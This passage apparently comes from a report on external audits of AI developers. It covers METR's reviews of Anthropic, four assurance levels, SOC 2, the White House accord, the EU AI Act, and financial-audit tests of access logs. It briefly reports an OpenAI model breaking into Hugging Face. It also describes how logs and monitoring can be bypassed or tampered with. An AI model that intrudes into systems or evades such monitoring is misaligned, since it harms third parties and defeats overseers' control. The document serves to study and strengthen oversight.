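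Readers of METR's report see less evidence than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

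Financial auditors don't publish their working papers, so redaction would matter less in an access audit than whether the reviewer can look beyond the material the company provides.

A reviewer who depends on company data can still disagree with the company. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data with METR for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

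Other reviews had less evidence to work with. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

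METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, mentions an internal survey of how staff use the company's models. This may be the closest these reviews come to an access audit, but a survey is a poor way to detect misuse that staff want to hide.

Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public would not see. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be adequate if a developer tried to game the review.

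Outside investigators worked under tighter conditions at OpenAI after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A fixed list of questions is a particular problem when checking whether records are complete, because the auditor is looking for something that nobody has mentioned. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in how an AI company monitors its own AI agents.

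Goyal and colleagues also ran an experiment on what an auditor needs to catch a dishonest answer. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditing program then tried to spot the substitutions, and its success depended on access to the classifier's inner layers. The classifiers were tiny, so the result may not carry over to large models, but it suggests that an auditor cannot always make up for poor access by collecting more of the same evidence.

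### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for stating how much an audit takes on trust.

| Level | Main evidence | What the auditor assumes | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of tests through an API, company statements, some interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Any intentional concealment |
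| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of logs, compute allocation records, internal documents and interviews | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are typical | Undisclosed training runs, "shadow" systems, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, full access to models, detailed logs, compute accounting | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
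| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | The company may be trying hard to deceive | New evasion methods, compromised hardware supplies, unknown flaws in cryptographic tools |

By these definitions, METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1. METR's 11-week assessment comes closer to AAL-2, although that level requires more direct access to key systems than METR seems to have had.

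The first two levels are meant for finding mistakes and negligence. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and interviews people in several departments, so the auditor might discover that the company skipped a required safety test. But an insider who hides a week of AI use is deceiving the auditor, even if everyone else at the company is honest. An AAL-2 auditor may have the relevant compute records and still never look at that week.

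AAL-3 could expose much deliberate concealment, because the auditor can examine anything and monitors the company continuously. But the auditor may miss it if the people hiding something can tamper with the monitoring equipment or get help from several parties. AAL-4 is the only level at which the auditor aims to rule out material deception, because the auditor no longer assumes that the monitoring is sound. Separate teams with no shared dependencies check the company, specialists attack the verification tools to find weaknesses, and whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting computing power the company has not accounted for.

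In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Much of the technology is missing. AAL-3 needs compute accounting backed by cryptographic proof of what the chips did, and AAL-4 also needs hardware attestation and destructive tests for tampering. Secure facilities for confidential tests had handled only small systems that were not in commercial use. The institutions are missing too. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors working for years under a body that can inspect the audit, and AAL-4 probably needs government involvement. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

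Cost is a smaller obstacle. Very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford any of these.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That seems realistic, but it means that even the recommended audit would assume away an access auditor's main worry. The higher levels might also need adapting. The paper's example of an AAL-3 finding is that no undisclosed training run exceeds an agreed threshold. The missing week could easily fall below such a threshold, and the missing queries certainly would.

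### What a SOC 2 report tests

Companies that sell software often have a more routine audit, which ends in a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

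Under the security criteria, a company should authorise people before giving them accounts, remove access they no longer need, watch its systems for signs of attack or error, and investigate what it finds. The company chooses the controls meant to achieve this, and the auditor tests them.

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every new account. The auditor gets a list of the accounts created during the year, picks 25 and asks for the approvals. If 5 percent of the accounts had no approval, the sample would have a 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor may also inspect the logging settings and ask for evidence that someone reviewed the alerts.

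If a SOC 2 audit had covered the logging settings on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the auditor might have noticed that logging was off. But the company describes the system that the report covers, and may include the product customers use and leave out the research computers. The SOC 2 criteria also do not require a record of every prompt to an internal model, or a comparison of that record with what the chips were doing.

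The auditor normally gets the list of accounts from the company too. A careful auditor checks that the list is complete, for example by watching an employee run the search that produces it. This guards against an employee who edits the list afterwards, but not against someone who has set up the system to omit an account. The missing week could therefore fall in a year with a clean SOC 2 report. The insider's account would have been approved and the gateway's logging would have been on, but the run would have bypassed the gateway.

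The AICPA has begun to offer SOC 2 examinations together with a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. This should give customers better evidence of how the agents behave, but it was not designed to show who uses a developer's unreleased models.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The first is a set of controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior. An internal team checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

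The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline.

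None of the commitments in these accounts specifies what evidence the auditor must obtain. An auditor could apparently satisfy the accord by reading the company's own reports about its controls, or could insist on confirmations from every cloud provider. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also does not specify who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound, and the December deadlines do not address it.

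The January standards could settle some of this, but they apply to the companies' internal controls rather than the auditor's evidence. The accord is also mainly about how models behave, such as whether they hack into other systems. An auditor could examine this thoroughly without asking which employees used a helpful-only model. The board committee may be the most useful part for an access audit, because it lets the auditor report to someone who does not work for the chief executive.

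### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging, but for a different purpose. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must be able to record events automatically. Their providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the act lists what most logs must contain, including when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and who verified the results. Such a log is quite close to the access log in this report's example, but being powerful is not enough to bring an internal language model under these rules.

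Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. It can also evaluate the model with the help of independent experts, and can request access through an API or to source code. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

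The Commission could presumably use these powers to ask for an access log where it bears on compliance. But the act does not expressly require a developer to log every use by its staff, and it does not require anyone to check the log against an outside record. It also exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so a developer might argue that the act does not cover a purely internal model. The threat of a fine gives a company a good reason to answer honestly, but it helps less if an insider has left a use of the model out of the log and the company submits that log in good faith.

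### How auditors test a company's own records

A financial auditor might object that this holds AI companies to an unfair standard. Banks confirm cash, but much of the evidence in a financial audit comes from the company itself, including payroll, contracts, stock records, and estimates of how long machines will last. AS 2310 does not require outside confirmation of most of this evidence. Auditors rely on it because they test it, and an access auditor could test access records too.

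Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of 2,000 unpaid invoices worth $30 million. The auditor can add up the list and compare the total with the main accounts. Next the auditor looks at how the company produced the list, including the dates and filters in the search, because a filter that drops one subsidiary would make the list incomplete without anyone lying. The auditor then tests in two directions:

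- From the list to the warehouse's shipping documents, to see whether the sales took place. This tests occurrence.
- From the shipping documents to the sales records, to see whether the company recorded every sale. This tests completeness.

Numbered documents also help an auditor spot gaps. If the warehouse's notes run from 5001 to 5400 and number 5217 is missing, the auditor can ask for it. Alternatively, the auditor can test the controls over the list, for example by checking who can change the software that produces it and whether anyone reviews the changes.

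The tests work largely because different people keep different records. A clerk who wants to hide a sale can delete the invoice, but the shipping note is in the warehouse, where someone else needs it to track the stock. For the same reason, companies try not to let the person who handles the cash also record it.

An AI company could apply that separation to its access log. The people who maintain the log would not use the most sensitive models, and would report to someone outside the research department, ideally with a direct line to the board committee. The auditor can test the separation by comparing the list of people who can change the gateway's settings with the list of people who can use the helpful-only model. Anyone on both lists could use the model and keep that use out of the log.

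Tracing carries over well from financial audits to AI audits. The department that assigns chips has a list of jobs, the security team has sign-in and badge records, and the safety team has reports of tests on particular models. An auditor can start from any of these and look for the matching log entry. How the auditor chooses items matters a great deal. Suppose the chips ran 40,000 jobs in a month, one of which accounts for the missing week. A random sample of 60 jobs would have a 0.15 percent chance of including it. But at 168,000 chip-hours it would be among the month's largest jobs, so an auditor who checked every job above 100,000 chip-hours would be certain to reach it if it was on the list. Financial auditors often check large payments this way.

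The missing queries are harder to detect because they don't run as a separate job. An auditor might find a memo that quotes an answer from the helpful-only model and check the log for the matching request, but only if the insider carelessly left the memo where others could find it.

Auditors can fill some of the gaps by interviewing engineers separately about whether anyone has ever asked them to run a job without logging it. The answers are most useful when the auditors choose whom to interview and no manager is in the room.

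With these tests, an access auditor could learn a good deal about what ordinary employees did. An engineer with a grudge would find it hard to remove their traces from the job list, the sign-in records and the log if different teams kept them. The tests would also catch many honest mistakes. The objection is right that company records can be good evidence. An access audit that relied heavily on them would still be much better than none.

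### When the suspects control the log

Separating departments offers much less protection against someone who manages them all. Senior managers can ignore the controls themselves or order their staff to do so, which auditors call management override. Under the PCAOB's standard on fraud, auditors must address this risk specifically by examining unusual accounting entries, checking management's estimates for bias, and asking for the business reason behind large transactions that seem out of the ordinary.

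An access auditor could look for similar signs, such as accounts exempt from logging, emergency access late at night, changes to the gateway's settings, or a large job with no stated purpose. A careless executive could well leave such signs, but each search starts with records that the company keeps, perhaps through teams that take orders from that executive. The internal records at McKesson & Robbins looked sound even though the officials who should have checked one another were allegedly working together.

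Financial auditors also have an advantage over access auditors because a genuine sale normally ends with a customer's payment arriving at a bank, while an internal query doesn't have to end in a payment. If a company invents sales for long enough, either the cash will be missing or someone will have to forge evidence from outside the company.

Interviews also depend on what employees are willing to say. An engineer who helped hide the run might confess, especially with legal protection and a promise of confidentiality. Others might say nothing because they fear for their jobs or believe the executive's explanation that the work was secret but legitimate.

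Financial auditors also ask senior managers to sign a letter stating that they have provided all relevant records. An access auditor could ask the chief executive to sign a similar statement that the log is complete. This would make lying riskier, and a refusal to sign would be a serious warning. But under auditing standards, such letters cannot replace other evidence, and the chief executive might be the person whose use is missing from the log.
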